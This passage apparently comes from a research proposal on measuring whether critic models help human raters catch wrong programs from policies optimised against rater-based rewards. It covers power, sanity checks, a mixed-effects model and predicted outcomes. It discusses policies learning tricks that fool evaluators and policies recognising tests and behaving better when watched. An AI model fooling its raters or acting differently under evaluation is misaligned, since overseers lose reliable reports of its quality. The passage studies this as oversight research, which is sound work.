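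About 320 raters could each judge 70 programs. Each rater works in one arm and sees outputs from all the policies in that arm, in random order, during the same few weeks. Each policy's outputs are the same in every arm where people judge it. If runs vary by 5 points, as assumed above, this design has 80% power to detect a rise of about 9 points in assisted false acceptance between the start and end of training, so 10 points is a reasonable threshold to set in advance for a rise that matters. Detecting a 5-point rise would require more runs as well as more judgments.

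**Checks on the experiment.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two useful checks, a comparison in which the true difference is zero and one in which researchers know there is a difference. This design already includes the first, because the fixed critic and the matched critic are the same model for the smallest policy at its starting point. Raters in those two arms should therefore accept about the same share of wrong outputs, and a gap of much more than 4 or 5 points would suggest that the groups of raters differ. For the second check, researchers can add programs with hidden bugs that a pilot group mostly accepted, together with critiques that correctly identify the bugs. If these critiques do not help raters catch the bugs, the raters are probably ignoring them.

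**Policies that recognise tests.** Stronger policies may more often recognise that they are being tested and write more careful programs than usual, which could make false acceptance appear to rise more slowly than it would in ordinary use. The policies never interact with the raters, so only the prompts need to look like ordinary work. Researchers can take prompts from real use, remove signs of a benchmark, and search the policy's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. They should compare false acceptance on outputs with and without such remarks at each strength level. A policy may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so finding no remarks does not rule the problem out.

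### The statistical model

A mixed-effects logistic model can use all the judgments of wrong outputs together. It estimates effects that apply to everyone, such as that of policy strength, along with variation between raters, questions and training runs. Researchers would fit it once for each of the two rewards based on ratings:

log odds of acceptance = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d* + *β*₂*g* + *β*₃*F* + *β*₄*M* + *β*₅*dF* + *β*₆*dM* + *β*₇*gF* + *β*₈*gM* + *β*₉*x* + *a* + *bd* + *q* + *o* + *rd*

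The measured quantities are:

- *d*, the square root of the KL distance from the starting point
- *g*, which is 0 for the smallest policy and 1 for the largest
- *F* and *M*, which are 1 for judgments made with the fixed and the matched critic, and 0 otherwise
- *x*, the difficulty of the question, measured by how often other models solve it

The remaining terms describe variation. A lenient rater has a high *a*, and a rater has a high *b* if optimised policies fool them unusually often. The terms *q* and *o* allow for questions and individual outputs that are more convincing than average. The term *r* gives each training run its own slope. It is multiplied by *d* because all runs of one size start from the same model and can differ only once training begins.

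With the matched critic, the log odds of acceptance rise by *β*₁ + *β*₆ for each unit of *d*. The main question is whether this sum is positive, which would mean that false acceptance rises among raters whose critic improves with the policy. The interaction term *β*₆ is negative if false acceptance rises more slowly among these raters than among raters without a critic. If *β*₁ is 0.4 and *β*₆ is −0.3, for example, the critic prevents three quarters of the rise in log odds. The difference between *β*₆ and *β*₅ measures how much of this reduction comes from upgrading the critic during training. Researchers convert the fitted rise into percentage points to compare it with the 10-point limit.

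Parts of this model have precedents in studies with people. Jain and colleagues tested for over-reliance with a logistic model that included an interaction between the type of assistance and whether the AI was right, plus a term for each participant. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) describes a similar analysis with model size as a fixed effect and separate terms for participants and questions. This model adds a term for training runs. Without it, the software would treat thousands of judgments of one run as evidence about the training method and report intervals that are much too narrow.

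Six runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary, so researchers should also calculate the rise in assisted false acceptance separately for each run and treat the six results as six observations. If this simpler analysis disagrees with the first, it is the safer one to rely on.

The formulas at the start of this section cannot fully describe such a design, so researchers should simulate it before they recruit anyone. They choose plausible values for every term, generate artificial verdicts, fit the model and record whether it detects the effect. They repeat this a thousand times, and the share of runs that detect the effect estimates the power. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) describes this approach for main effects and interactions in a multilevel logistic model. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers a quicker check for two proportions,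 with an optional simulation for questions that are hard for both models.

A simulation can also show that an experiment has more power to detect some effects than others. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) simulated an experiment with 1,800 people in four equal groups. Power was practically 100% for both main effects and 90% for the interaction.

The experiment should have one main comparison, the rise in false acceptance with the matched critic for policies trained on assisted verdicts. Researchers should adjust the other comparisons for the number of tests, because when there are many, some will look significant by chance. Elasky and colleagues reported about 30 comparisons and treated them as several exploratory groups. The same three gains remained significant after they adjusted for the five main comparisons.

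### What each view predicts

The table gives the change in false acceptance that each view predicts between the start and end of training for the largest policy.

| View | No critic | Fixed critic | Matched critic | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques keep pace with policies | Rises | May rise | Rises by less than 10 points, even after training on assisted verdicts | A clear rise of 10 points or more with the matched critic |
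| Policies outrun their evaluators | Rises | Rises | Rises by 10 points or more, especially after training on assisted verdicts | A rise with no critic, but an interval entirely below 10 points with the matched critic |
| Existing experiments have not isolated the effect | Rises little more than under the true reward | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | A much larger rise than under the true reward in nearly every run |

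The first two views both allow false acceptance to rise when the policy improves and the critic stays the same, so the fixed critic does not distinguish them. It only shows how much the upgrades contribute.

The third view, unlike the others, concerns the cause of the earlier results. If the unassisted rate hardly rises once the policy has full information and a reasonable reward, the training faults probably inflated the increase that Wen and colleagues measured. But a flat assisted rate would then be weak evidence that critiques can keep pace, because there would be little rise for them to offset. The researchers would have to train for longer or use harder problems to test the first two views.

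The results should also not count as support for the optimistic view if the matched critic raises false rejection by more than the agreed limit. The 700 correct outputs in each cell give about 80% power to detect an increase from 10% to 15%.

Some results would leave the main question open. An estimated rise of 6 points with an interval from 0 to 12 is compatible with both of the first two views, and researchers should respond by adding training runs. If four runs show no rise and two show a rise of 30 points, the average of 10 matches none of the runs. Researchers should then look for the trick that the policies in those two runs learned, and test whether a critic trained on examples of it can expose it in new outputs.
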